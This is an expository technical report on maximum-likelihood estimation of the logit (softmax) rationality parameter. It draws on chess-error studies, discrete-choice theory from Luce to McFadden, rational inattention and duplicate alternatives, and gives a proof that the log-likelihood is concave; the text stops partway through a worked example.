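# Estimating how noisily an agent follows optimal play: maximum likelihood for the logit rationality parameter, and when the log-likelihood is concave

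## What is estimated and what the observer must know first

An agent, whether a person, an animal or a program, seldom takes the best available action every time. The rationality parameter is a single number that measures how closely the agent's choices follow the best action. Experimental economists, psychologists and roboticists all estimate it from a record of what the agent did and a list of what each available action was worth.

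Suppose a player in a board game has three legal moves, worth 3, 2 and 0 points. An observer knows these values and sees which move the player makes, then watches the same player decide in forty more positions with other moves and other values. The observer wants one number for how reliably this player picks good moves. A good measure has to use the values of all the moves, including those the player didn't choose. The share of decisions in which the player found the best move is a worse measure because it treats a move that gives up a hundredth of a point the same as one that loses the game. It also overrates a player who happened to face easy positions.

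The usual tool is the logit choice rule, which computer scientists call softmax. Write u(a) for the value of action a. The agent then takes a with probability

P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The rationality parameter λ is the only unknown. (The exponential is less arbitrary than it looks: it follows from assumptions about random influences on the agent that the observer does not see.) At λ = 0 every exponential equals 1 and the agent chooses uniformly at random. As λ grows without limit, the probability of every inferior action shrinks to zero and the agent always takes the best action, or splits its choices evenly among the best if several tie. Many authors borrow a term from physics and work with the temperature T = 1/λ, so that a high temperature means noisy choice. For the three moves above the rule gives:

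| λ | T | move worth 3 | move worth 2 | move worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 42.2% | 34.6% | 23.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.001% |

In other literatures, the same parameter is written as β, θ, μ or α and called inverse temperature, precision or sensitivity. This report uses λ throughout, even where a source uses another letter.

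With only two actions, the rule depends only on the difference between their values. If the better action is worth d more than the other, the agent takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λd)). Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, draw this curve for λ = 0.2 and λ = 2. At a gap of 5, the agent with λ = 0.2 picks the better action 73% of the time, and the agent with λ = 2 picks it practically always. When the gap is zero, both agents choose at even odds. The formula also makes large errors rarer than small ones. An agent with λ = 1 chooses the worse action 27% of the time when it is worth one point less, 5% when it is worth three points less, and 0.7% when it is worth five points less. Each additional point of difference multiplies the odds against the error by exp(λ).

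### Where the values come from

The observer must specify the values u(a) before estimating λ, which measures how closely the agent's choices follow them. This is easy in laboratory experiments, where the experimenter states a payoff for each action and can use it as u(a). But this assumes that the subject cares only about the money. When that is doubtful, u(a) contains unknowns that the observer must estimate along with λ.

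Often the payoff depends on what somebody else does. In *The Impact of Humanoid Affect Expression on Human Behavior*, Roth, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) had people attack one of eight gates, some of them guarded, first against a computer and then against a talking robot. Each gate carried a reward for an unguarded attack and a penalty for a guarded one. The value of a gate was its expected payoff, which is the reward times the probability of no guard plus the penalty times the probability of a guard. A gate with a reward of 8, a penalty of −4 and a guard one time in four is worth 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 4 = 5. The researchers could calculate these values because they held the defender's strategy fixed and knew it. They could then estimate a λ for each player, though the pilot had only two players.

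In a sequence of decisions, an action's value has to include what comes later. The standard choice is the optimal long-run value, which is what the agent gets by taking the action and then playing perfectly. Chess is an unusually clean example because computers have solved every position with at most six pieces by working backwards from finished games. The results are stored in tablebases, which list whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss under best play. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used these tables to check 24.6 million decisions by online amateurs and 880,000 from top-level tournaments. They counted a move as a blunder if it worsened the outcome under best play. If a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, they will blunder in a fraction b/(c(n − b) + b) of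 positions with n legal moves and b blunders. This curve fitted the data well with c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the tournament players. When half the legal moves are blunders, these values give blunder rates of about 6% for the amateurs and 1% for the tournament players.

If the observer codes a sound move as 1 and a blunder as 0, this is exactly the logit rule with exp(λ) = c, so λ is about 2.7 for the amateurs and 4.6 for the tournament players. A drawback of this coding, as Anderson and colleagues point out, is that turning a win into a draw counts the same as turning it into a loss.

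### Inferring chess skill from moves

Most chess positions have far more than six pieces, so the observer must rely on an engine, a program that searches ahead and scores each move in hundredths of a pawn (centipawns). Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, uses these scores directly in the logit rule, with temperatures of about 10 centipawns for experts, 50 for intermediate players and 100 for beginners. If the best move beats the second best by half a pawn and the player considers only those two, the expert chooses the best move 99% of the time, the intermediate player 73% and the beginner 62%. Barthelemy chose these temperatures from the order of magnitude in earlier data rather than fitting them to the moves of particular players.

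In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) fitted a model to chess moves, aiming to rate players by the quality of their decisions rather than their results. They used tournament games between players with nearly equal Elo ratings (the standard scale computed from results, on which a master has about 2200 and a world champion about 2800). The engine Rybka 3 scored up to 50 moves in each position. They excluded the first eight turns of every game and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead, which left at least 5,000 decisions per rating level.

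Their model shares the logit idea that a move's probability depends on its value relative to the alternatives, but it departs from the plain rule at several points. It starts by rescaling the engine's scores, because players ahead or behind care less about a given loss. Dropping from level to one pawn down counts as 0.69, and dropping from three pawns up to two pawns up counts as only 0.29. Each move i, with rescaled loss δᵢ relative to the best move, then gets a weight

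yᵢ = exp(−(δᵢ/s)^c),

where s, the sensitivity, is small for players who notice small differences, and c, the consistency, governs how well a player avoids poor moves generally. In a plain logit model c would equal 1, the probabilities would be proportional to the weights, and λ would be 1/s. Regan and Haworth found c between 0.43 and 0.545. They also got better results from a different conversion, in which the best move has probability p₀ and every other move has probability p₀ raised to the power 1/yᵢ.

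The plain logit rule and Regan and Haworth's formula differ most in practice for small losses. Suppose s = 0.1 and c = 0.5, close to the fitted values at Elo 2400, and the best move has probability 50%. Regan and Haworth's formula then gives a move with a rescaled loss of 0.1 a probability of 15%. For a loss of 0.01, it gives 39%, while a plain logit rule tuned to agree at 0.1 gives 44%. Players also chose the first-listed of several equally scored moves more often than the others. No logit rule on those scores can reproduce this pattern, and Regan and Haworth added a small correction for it. In his lecture notes for the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 5B (Thu 2/29)*, Regan maintains that the log-linear approach fails in chess, at least as so far implemented.

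The fitted parameters track skill. For games from 2006 to 2009, s falls from 0.165 at Elo 1600 to 0.078 at Elo 2700, and the share of decisions in which players chose the engine's first move rises from 43% to 56%. Values of s at a given rating were nearly the same in the late 1970s and early 1990s, so Regan and Haworth concluded that Elo ratings had seen little or no inflation. But they estimated that the engine, at the search depth they used, played at a level of about 2650 to 2700, so when a 2700 player disagreed with it, the engine may have been wrong. Anderson and colleagues object to engine scores for a related reason. An engine can score one move above another when both lead to the same result, so a count of "errors" can include moves that did no harm as well as the player's real mistakes.

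An earlier one-parameter model shows how much the choice of value scale can matter. Di Fatta, Haworth and Regan, in *Skill Rating by Bayesian Inference*, made the probability of a move proportional to (loss + 0.1)^(−c), with the loss in pawns. This is the logit rule with λ = c if the observer defines a move's value as −log(loss + 0.1). Their estimate of c rose steadily from 1.07 at Elo 2100 to 1.32 at Elo 2700. With those estimates, a move that loses one pawn is 8% as likely as the best move at Elo 2100 and 4% as likely at Elo 2700.

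Some recent work on move-based ratings leaves out the alternative moves altogether. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (Zhou, Fu and Yang, 2026) compares the centipawn loss of each move with the loss expected at the player's current rating, and uses the evidence accumulated over a game to correct the Elo rating. The corrected rating responds faster to changes in skill than Elo alone. But a single loss figure per move cannot distinguish a position with one good move from a position with a dozen about equally good moves, and a loss of 30 centipawns is more informative about skill in the first.

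### Which actions were available

The sum in the logit rule runs over every action the agent could have taken, so the observer also needs a list of those actions. In chess the rules supply the list, but researchers sometimes shorten it to save computing time. Di Fatta and colleagues kept only the engine's ten best moves. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) used the engine's scores for the six best moves. If the player chose a different move, it measured that move by how much the engine's evaluation changed after it was played.

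Shortening the list of moves does not necessarily bias the estimate of λ, because under the logit rule the odds of choosing a over b are exp(λ(u(a) − u(b))), whatever else is on the list. An observer who keeps only the six best moves and drops every decision in which the player chose any other move loses information but can still recover λ. The estimate comes out too low if the observer instead keeps those decisions and adds only the played move to the list. Each of them then counts as a choice of the worst of seven moves, and the many other bad moves that the player avoided are left out.

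Listing actions that the agent never had, or never noticed, is a more serious mistake. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she has not seen the cheaper, fuller pack beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both and tries to infer what she wants will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and paying more. If the observer instead knows that the cheaper pack is better and is estimating λ, the same mistake makes the shopper look as if she chose at random, because the best-fitting non-negative λ is 0 after any number of such purchases. The mistake can also bias the estimate upwards, since the agent gets credit for avoiding terrible actions that it could not have taken.

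In simulations with small grid worlds, Freedman and colleagues found that a wrong list often did not change the robot's later behavior, and the median loss was zero for every kind of mismatch they tried. The worst losses occurred when the robot's list included the best option, the person's list did not, and the person's list also had options missing from the robot's. These losses could be ten times the largest losses under milder mismatches. An observer can tell that its list is missing an option as soon as the agent takes that option, but it gets no such evidence when the list includes an option the agent overlooked.

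### The unit of value

Adding the same constant L to every value leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies each exponential in the rule by exp(λL), and this factor cancels between the numerator and denominator. The observer therefore doesn't need to know where zero lies on the value scale. Goeree and colleagues note that adding a constant does change the probabilities under the simplest form of Luce's ratio rule, which makes them proportional to payoffs. With payoffs of 1 and 2, the better action has probability 67%, but with payoffs of 11 and 12 it has probability 52%.

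Multiplying every value by K leaves the products λu(a), and therefore the choice probabilities, unchanged only if λ is divided by K. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, describe λ as measured in units of inverse utility. An estimate of 0.5 with payoffs in dollars describes the same behaviour as an estimate of 0.005 with payoffs in cents. Temperature has the same unit as the values and is often easier to interpret. Here it is 2 dollars, or 200 cents, and an agent choosing between two actions whose values differ by that amount takes the better one 73% of the time.

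λ therefore means little without its unit, and estimates from differently scaled tasks can't be compared directly. In *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) pooled 13,863 observations from ten experiments that used different payoff units. A point was worth one cent in some experiments, ten cents in one, and a one-percent chance of winning a couple of dollars in several. They converted all payoffs to expected cents before fitting. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, who in 1995 introduced the use of the logit rule for equilibrium in games, had converted payoffs to 1982 US cents, according to the notebook *Doing statistical game theory*.

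Conversion corrects only for the difference in units. People may value a cent differently when playing for 5 dollars than when playing for 30, in which case the same person will show a different λ in each task even after conversion. Conversion is impossible between tasks with no common currency, such as chess and the gate game. For these, it makes more sense to compare what the estimates imply, such as how often each agent takes the best action or how much value it gives up on average.

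### Likelihood, its maximum, and concavity

Once the values, actions and unit are fixed, each λ assigns a probability to what the agent did. Suppose a player faces ten decisions between two moves, the better one always worth one point more, and gets eight right. At λ = 0, each choice has probability one half, and the exact sequence of choices has probability 0.00098. The sequence's probability rises to 0.0059 at λ = 1 but falls to 0.0015 at λ = 3, because a player that precise would rarely make two mistakes in ten decisions. The likelihood is this probability treated as a function of λ, with the data held fixed.

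The maximum likelihood estimate, λ̂, is the value of λ that makes the observed choices most probable. In the example, λ̂ = 1.39 per point, where the rule gives the better move a probability of 80%. The likelihood at that value is the probability of the observed choices if λ were 1.39, not the probability that λ equals 1.39. Because the likelihood multiplies one probability per decision, it becomes tiny after a few hundred decisions. In practice one therefore uses the log-likelihood, ℓ(λ), which adds the logarithms of those probabilities and peaks at the same λ. In the example, it is −6.93 at λ = 0, −5.00 at the peak and −6.49 at λ = 3.

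Any fault in the model carries over to the method's estimates. Regan and Haworth tried the method on their chess data but gave it up because the fitted parameters poorly predicted how often players would choose the engine's first move and how much value they would lose on average. They instead chose parameters that made the played moves fall at the right percentiles of the predicted probabilities.

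If the log-likelihood is concave, a search for its highest point cannot get stuck on a lower peak. A function of one variable is concave if its slope never increases from left to right. Once such a function starts to fall, it cannot rise again, so every local maximum is also the global one. In the example, the slope of the log-likelihood is 8 − 10P, where P is the probability of the better move. Since P grows with λ, the slope falls as λ increases. The likelihood itself also has a single peak, but it is not concave, because its slope increases again as it flattens out towards zero on the right.

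Reverdy and Leonard (2015), in *Parameter estimation in softmax decision-making models with linear objective functions*, stress that when the log-likelihood is concave, off-the-shelf optimisation software can find the estimate. They also describe a case in which the choices contain no information about λ. If all the actions in every decision have the same value, the rule gives each of m actions probability 1/m whatever λ is, so the log-likelihood is a horizontal line, which is still concave.

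## The discrete-choice theory behind the logit rule

Psychologists, economists and information theorists have each derived the logit rule from different assumptions. The parameter λ measures something different in each derivation, which affects what an observer can conclude from an estimate of it.

### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce assumed that the odds between two actions do not depend on what else is available. A diner who picks fish twice as often as pasta from a menu of two should still do so after the restaurant adds soup. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) notes that Luce saw it as a natural benchmark for choice behaviour. The logit rule has this property, so an observer can drop some of a chess engine's moves from the list and still recover λ.

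The axiom leads to a formula in a few steps. Suppose the agent takes every available action with some positive probability. Pick any action r as a reference and let w(a) be the odds of choosing a over r. Under the axiom these odds are the same on every list, so the probabilities on any list are proportional to the weights:

P(a) = w(a) / Σ w(b).

The weight function w must be exponential if we also assume that an action's weight depends only on its value and increases with it, and that adding any constant L to every value leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The ratio w(u + L)/w(u) then cannot depend on u. The only increasing functions with this property are w(u) = C exp(λu) with λ > 0, and C cancels from the choice probabilities.

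In this derivation λ is just the rate at which the log-odds rise with value, and the axiom doesn't explain why choices are noisy. According to *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000), psychologists in this tradition took individual choice to be intrinsically probabilistic, whereas the economists who followed treated it as deterministic and attributed the randomness to the analyst's lack of information.

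### Noise from influences the observer does not see

The economists' view goes back to another psychologist, L. L. Thurstone, who in 1927 was looking for laws of how people compare stimuli. In his model, a person draws a value for each stimulus from a normal distribution around its mean and picks the one with the higher draw. This is a random utility model, in which the agent always maximises a utility that includes a random term. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, explains that the idea appealed to economists because one person who draws fresh tastes for every decision is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but differing tastes, each of whom decides once.

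The economist Jacob Marschak, partly in work with H. D. Block, introduced Thurstone's and Luce's results to economics in 1960. Block and Marschak proved that some random utility model lies behind every Luce model, but their proof did not construct one. A. Marley found a simpler proof that did. McFadden then established that if the random terms are independent and identically distributed, only one family of distributions yields Luce's formula. This is the type I extreme-value or Gumbel distribution (McFadden's survey calls it Weibull), in which a draw falls below x with probability

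F(x) = exp(−exp(−λx)).

To derive the logit rule from the Gumbel distribution with scale 1/λ, let the agent's full utility from action a be u(a) + ε(a). The observer knows u(a), but only the agent sees the error ε(a). Suppose first that ε(a) = x. Action a then beats another action b if ε(b) is below x + u(a) − u(b), which has probability exp(−exp(−λ(x + u(a) − u(b)))). Because the errors are independent, the probability that a beats all its rivals is the product of these probabilities over every other action b.

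The error of a can take any value, so the next step is to multiply this product by the density of ε(a), which is λ exp(−λx) exp(−exp(−λx)), and integrate over x. The exponents add up, which gives

P(a) = ∫ λ exp(−λx) exp(−S exp(−λx)) dx, with S = Σ exp(−λ(u(a) − u(b))).

The sum S runs over all available actions, and the term for a equals 1. Substituting t = exp(−λx) turns the integral into ∫ exp(−St) dt from zero to infinity, which equals 1/S. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/S by exp(λu(a)) gives the logit rule.

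The same distribution ties λ to the size of the errors. Let z = λε be the rescaled error. Then exp(−z) follows the standard exponential distribution, so the average of exp(sz) is Γ(1 − s), where Γ is the gamma function. The second derivative of log Γ(1 − s) at s = 0 is the variance of z, and it equals 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. Dividing by λ gives

standard deviation of ε = π/(λ√6) ≈ 1.28/λ.

With λ = 0.5 per dollar, the unseen influences on each action have a standard deviation of 2.57 dollars. Barthelemy's chess temperatures of 10, 50 and 100 centipawns correspond to standard deviations of 13, 64 and 128 centipawns.

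On this reading, λ depends on what the observer knows as much as on the agent. Suppose an observer learns that some shoppers have a nut allergy and accounts for it in u(a). The errors shrink and λ rises, though no shopper has changed. A pooled estimate has a similar ambiguity. If 27% of choices go to the option worth one point less, every person may choose it 27% of the time, or 27% of the people may always choose it because they like it better. The observer can tell these cases apart only by watching the same people decide more than once.

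Matějka and McKay find no clear economic or psychological justification for assuming that the errors follow an extreme-value distribution. Its main advantage is convenience. Normal errors give no closed formula for three or more actions, and in 1976 McFadden judged the numerical calculation demanding for four or five alternatives and impractical for more. The choice of distribution matters most for large mistakes. When λ = 1 and both distributions have the same standard deviation, an agent choosing between two actions whose values differ by one point takes the worse one 27% of the time with extreme-value errors and 29% with normal errors. When the gap is ten points, the figures are one time in 22,000 and one in 57 million. A single very large mistake therefore lowers the estimated precision much more if the observer assumes normal errors.

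### What McFadden added

Thurstone and Luce gave formulas for choice probabilities, but a transport planner does not know what a bus ride is worth to a commuter. In McFadden's conditional logit model the value of an alternative is a weighted sum of its observed attributes,

u(a) = β₁x₁(a) + … + β_K x_K(a),

where the x's might be fare and travel time, and the observer estimates the weights β from people's choices. Writing in Access Magazine, he described a population with varying tastes, in which the attributes of the alternatives set a tipping point where people switch from one to another.

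Only the products λβ can be estimated from choices, so users of the model usually set λ to 1 and treat the products as the weights. Suppose the fitted weights are −0.5 per dollar of fare and −0.1 per minute of travel. Their ratio implies that a traveller would pay 20 cents to save a minute, or 12 dollars to save an hour. If the observer measures value in dollars, λ is the size of the fare weight, 0.5 per dollar. The simplest case is when the observer already knows the values. Value is then the only attribute and λ is its weight, so McFadden's statistical results apply directly to λ.

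In 1965, McFadden wrote a computer program for maximum likelihood estimation of logit models with several alternatives, prompted by Phoebe Cottingham's work on highway route selection. While visiting Chicago in 1966–67, he learned that John Cragg and Henri Theil had been working along the same lines, and statisticians studying biological assays were developing the model independently. His 1974 paper "Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior" connected the statistics to an economic theory of how a population chooses. When he shared the 2000 economics prize with James Heckman, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences singled out the derivation of the model from this theory as new, since logit models with several alternatives had existed for some years.

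The 1976 survey states that the model's log-likelihood is strictly concave, provided the attributes vary enough for the choices to be informative, and that its matrix of second derivatives does not depend on which alternatives people chose. McFadden concluded that programmers could write efficient software to compute the estimates, and he listed several programs already in use. The next section gives the log-likelihood and the proof for a single λ.

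### Noise as the price of precision

An agent may also be noisy because precision takes effort. Let q(a) be its default probabilities, meaning how it would act if it made no effort at all. It can move to other probabilities p(a), but it pays a cost proportional to the relative entropy Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)), a standard measure of how far p is from q. If each unit costs 1/λ, the agent maximises

Σ p(a)u(a) − (1/λ) Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)).

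The best probabilities are

p*(a) = q(a) exp(λu(a)) / Σ q(b) exp(λu(b)).

To see why, we can use this formula to rewrite the objective as (1/λ) log Σ q(b) exp(λu(b)) minus 1/λ times the relative entropy between p and p*. The first term does not depend on p, and the relative entropy is zero when p = p* and positive otherwise. If the default is to choose uniformly at random, q cancels, leaving the plain logit rule.

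For the earlier moves worth 3, 2 and 0, with λ = 1, random play has an average value of 1.67 and no penalty. Always playing the best move has a value of 3 and a penalty of log 3 = 1.10, for a net value of 1.90. The logit probabilities have an average value of 2.64 and a penalty of 0.38, for a net value of 2.25, the highest of any mixture.

With a uniform default, relative entropy is a constant minus the entropy of p, the usual measure of its randomness. So the logit rule is also the most random way to behave while achieving a given average value, 2.64 in this example. The physicist E. T. Jaynes derived the same distribution in 1957 by connecting statistical mechanics with information theory. This argument requires no theory of effort, so an observer can use it when they know only the agent's average value and want to assume nothing else.

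Several papers give the cost a concrete meaning. *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes* (Mattsson and Weibull, 2000) treats it as the disutility of the effort needed to implement a desired outcome, and states axioms that single out a cost function leading to the logit rule. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information-processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2013) treats it as a cost of information processing and uses free energy, a quantity from physics, as the objective.

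In Matějka and McKay's model, the agent does not know what the actions are worth and chooses what to learn before deciding, paying a fixed price per unit of uncertainty removed. They motivate this price as a charge for each yes-or-no question the agent asks. Since one such question removes at most log 2 = 0.69 units, λ = 0.5 per dollar corresponds to 1.39 dollars per fully informative question. The choice probabilities have the form p* above, where q(a) is now the probability that the agent takes a before learning anything about the particular case. They reduce to the plain logit rule if the actions look alike to the agent beforehand.

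A plain logit fit can mislead when the actions do not look alike to the agent in advance. Suppose one of two actions is always worth a point more than the other, and the agent believes with probability 64% that the first is better. At λ = 1, Matějka and McKay's formula implies that the agent takes the first action 80% of the time overall. The agent takes the first action 92% of the time when it is better, but takes the second only 40% of the time when the second is better. An observer who sees only decisions where the first action is better will estimate λ at 2.4, and one who sees only decisions where the second is better will estimate it at 0. If the sample mixes these cases 64 to 36, as the agent expects, the agent takes the better action 73% of the time and the observer estimates λ correctly at 1.

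### The same choices under both readings

In the random utility reading, the agent makes no mistakes, and the noise comes from what the observer doesn't know. In the cost reading, the agent does take inferior actions, because avoiding them would take too much effort. Both readings give the same probabilities, and therefore the same likelihoods, when the actions and their values are fixed and the default is uniform. No amount of data from that setting can distinguish them.

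The two readings give different answers about whether the agent would benefit from help. If a helper always plays the move worth 3, a random utility agent with λ = 1 gets 3 on average. Choosing for itself, it would get log(exp(3) + exp(2) + 1) = 3.35 (with errors shifted to average zero), because it could act on reasons the helper does not see. An agent with control costs gets 3 with the helper and 2.25 without. The two readings also value long lists of actions differently, as Mattsson and Weibull point out in general terms. Given ten actions all worth 3, the random utility agent expects 5.30, because it can pick the one with the largest error, while the agent with control costs expects 3.

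Changing the stakes can help distinguish these explanations. Doubling them leaves λ per dollar unchanged if information has a constant price, or if the noise comes from unseen influences whose size doesn't depend on the payoffs. But Matějka and McKay also discuss an agent with a fixed capacity for information. That agent chooses with the same probabilities as before, so its λ per dollar halves.

In any random utility model, adding an action cannot make an existing one more likely to be chosen. Matějka and McKay construct a case where it does. One action pays 1 in a rare state of the world and 0 otherwise, and a safe action always pays 1/2. Finding out the state is not worthwhile, so the agent takes the safe action. Adding a third action, with a large gain in the common state and an equally large loss in the rare one, makes it worthwhile to find out. An agent that learns it is in the rare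 state may then take the first action, which it never took before.

Recent econometric work allows for both kinds of noise. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, combine tastes that only the agent knows with payoffs that are costly to learn about, so the agent's choice is partly random even from its own point of view. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) shows that an observer can recover both the distribution of tastes and the cost of information, given one observed variable that shifts a known part of the payoff and another that shifts only the cost of information. For example, the first might be a price cut that buyers know about, and the second a clearer label.

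Good fit alone is weak evidence for either reading. In *Estimation of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, Zhu (2026) calibrated an experiment to the ModeCanada travel data and found that a combined model fitted the sample about as well as an ordinary logit with full information. The combined model, however, came closer to the true preferences over uncertain travel time and better predicted the response to faster journeys. Zhu took the cost of information as known, so the experiment does not show that it could be recovered from choices alone.

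### Listing an action twice

In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu objected that IIA fails when two actions are nearly the same. In the best-known version of his example, a traveller is indifferent between the bus and the train and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a second bus that differs only in colour, which the traveller does not care about. We would expect the traveller to still take the train half the time and each bus a quarter of the time. The logit rule instead gives each of the three options a probability of 1/3 at every λ, because their values are equal.

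The problem is the assumption that errors are independent. A traveller who dislikes sitting in traffic will value both the red bus and the blue bus less, so the errors for the two buses are correlated. Replacing the extreme-value distribution with a normal one does not help, because any independent and identically distributed errors give three equally good options equal chances. McFadden made the same point with a pony and two bicycles, and concluded that a better model had to account for how similar the alternatives are. The nested logit model, which he and Moshe Ben-Akiva developed in the 1970s, allows the errors of similar alternatives to be correlated. The later mixed logit model averages the logit rule over subpopulations with different tastes, and can approximate any well-behaved random utility model arbitrarily closely.

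Duplicates also distort λ when the values differ. Suppose the bus is worth one point more than the train, and the traveller takes it on eight days out of ten without caring about its colour. The fitted λ depends on how the observer writes the list:

| Actions on the observer's list | Fitted λ per point |
|---|---|
| bus, train | 1.39 |
| red bus, blue bus, train | 0.69 |
| bus, red train, blue train | 2.08 |

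If the list has k copies of the better action and m copies of the worse, the estimate solves k exp(λ)/(k exp(λ) + m) = 0.8, so λ̂ = log 4 − log(k/m). Extra copies of the better action make the traveller look noisier, because a random chooser would pick one of them more often, while extra copies of the worse action have the opposite effect. If the two values differ by d points instead of one, doubling the copies of either action shifts the estimate by 0.69/d, so the distortion is largest when the actions are close in value.

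The data may not reveal a violation of IIA. Jerry Hausman and McFadden proposed a test of IIA in 1984 that compares the estimate from the full list of options with the estimate from a subset of it. If the traveller took the red bus four times, the blue bus four times and the train twice, the full list gives an estimate of 0.69. Dropping the blue bus leaves four choices against two, and the estimate is still 0.69. The discrepancy appears only if the observer also has data from days when a single bus ran. On those days the odds of taking the bus over the train are four to one, and the estimate is 1.39.

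The simplest remedy is to merge actions that the agent regards as the same. Alternatively, the observer can keep the longer list and set the default probabilities q(a) to a quarter for each bus and a half for the train, which brings the estimate back to 1.39. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) uses defaults in this way, so that splitting an option into finer ones need not change the predicted choice. In Matějka and McKay's model, the agent itself merges two actions if it knows their payoffs are equal.

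Partial similarity is harder to handle. In one of Matějka and McKay's examples, each bus is equally likely to be fast (worth 1) or slow (worth 0), and the train is always worth 1/2. If the two buses always have the same speed, the agent takes one of the buses half the time. If exactly one bus is fast each time, the agent never takes the train. Each option has the same average value in both cases, so an observer who assigns values from these averages cannot predict the difference.

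Duplicates don't change the estimate of λ if every action has the same number of them, because the extra factor cancels. An observer of an auction can therefore list bids in dollars or in cents, as long as the hundred bids that replace each dollar bid have practically the same value. A list with fine steps for low bids and coarse steps for high ones is riskier, because a bidder choosing at random from it would be likely to bid low, and the estimate of λ then depends on whether the good bids are low or high.

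## Writing the log-likelihood and proving it concave

Suppose an observer has recorded n decisions. In decision k the agent took action aₖ, and each available action b had a value uₖ(b) that the observer fixed beforehand. The list of actions may differ from one decision to the next. Taking the logarithm of the logit rule and adding up over the decisions gives

ℓ(λ) = Σₖ [λuₖ(aₖ) − log Σ_b exp(λuₖ(b))].

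The first part is linear in λ, with slope equal to the total value of the actions the agent took. Apart from λ, the second part depends only on the actions that were available.

Machine-learning researchers maximise the same function when they adjust how confident a classifier is. The classifier's scores for the possible labels correspond to the action values, and the correct label corresponds to the chosen action. *VOLTA* (2026) and *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) both analyse this adjustment in terms of 1/T, where T is the temperature. Since 1/T is λ, their results apply directly to agents.

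### The slope and the curvature

For a single decision, let Z(λ) = Σ exp(λu(b)). The derivative of log Z is

Z′/Z = Σ u(b) exp(λu(b)) / Z = Σ P(b)u(b).

This is the average value that an agent with parameter λ would obtain in that decision. Writing it as E_λ(u), the slope of the log-likelihood is

ℓ′(λ) = Σₖ [uₖ(aₖ) − E_λ(uₖ)],

which is the value the agent obtained minus the value the model expects. If the agent did better than the model expects at some λ, the slope there is positive and a slightly larger λ fits better.

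Differentiating log Z a second time gives Z″/Z − (Z′/Z)². This is the average squared value minus the square of the average value, which is the variance of the value when the agent chooses with parameter λ. Hence

ℓ″(λ) = −Σₖ Var_λ(uₖ).

A variance cannot be negative, so the slope never increases and the log-likelihood is concave.

*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024), which presents a game-playing program called Albatross, reaches the same conclusion by comparing actions in pairs. The variance in one decision equals

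½ Σ_a Σ_b P(a)P(b)(u(a) − u(b))²,

and no term in this sum is negative. (The printed proof drops the probability weights partway through, but the argument works if one keeps them.) The formula also settles when the curve is strictly concave, meaning that its slope always decreases. Every action has a positive probability under the logit rule, so the sum is zero only if all the actions have the same value. One decision with unequal values is enough to make the whole log-likelihood strictly concave, because the other decisions can't bend it upwards. The same condition makes λ identified, since the choice probabilities in that decision then change with λ.

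A strictly concave curve can still be almost straight. With two actions whose values differ by d, the variance is d²P(1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing the better one. At λ = 1 this is 0.42 for a gap of 2, but only 0.0025 for a gap of 0.1 and 0.0045 for a gap of 10. The agent's choice is close to a coin toss when the gap is tiny and almost certain when it is huge, so a small change in λ has little effect in either case. Strict concavity means there is at most one maximum, but there may be none, because the curve may keep rising as λ increases without limit.

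The chosen actions aₖ do not appear in ℓ″, so the observer can calculate the curvature at any λ before the agent chooses anything. If two agents face the same decisions, their log-likelihoods differ only by a linear function of λ. The better agent's log-likelihood has a greater slope at every λ, so it peaks at a larger λ.

The proof also works for games if the observer fixes the other players' behaviour before estimating λ. Albatross estimates λ for its partner in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, and values the partner's actions as if everyone else played at the highest λ used in training. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) fits λ to language models' choices round by round, using an estimate of the opponent's behaviour. The values stay constant during both fits, so both log-likelihoods are concave. The proof fails if the values change with λ, as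 they do when all the players respond to one another's noise.

λ doesn't have to be constant either, provided that it changes in a known way. Reverdy and Leonard give the example of an agent whose temperature at decision t is ν/log t, so that it becomes more precise over time. Multiplying every value in decision t by log t turns this into the ordinary problem, with 1/ν in place of λ.

### Matching the average value

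At the maximum the slope is zero, so

Σₖ uₖ(aₖ) = Σₖ E_λ̂(uₖ).

The estimate is the λ at which the agent's expected total value under the model equals the total it obtained. Bierlaire's *Maximum likelihood estimation* gives the corresponding condition for the conditional logit, where each attribute's total over the chosen alternatives must equal its expected total under the fitted model.

Take an agent that faces the same decision ten times, with actions worth 2, 1 and 0. It takes the best action seven times, the middle one twice and the worst once. It has obtained 7 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 16 points, an average of 1.6. With x = exp(λ), the three actions have weights x², x and 1, and the condition becomes

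(2x² + x)/(x² + x + 1) = 1.6.

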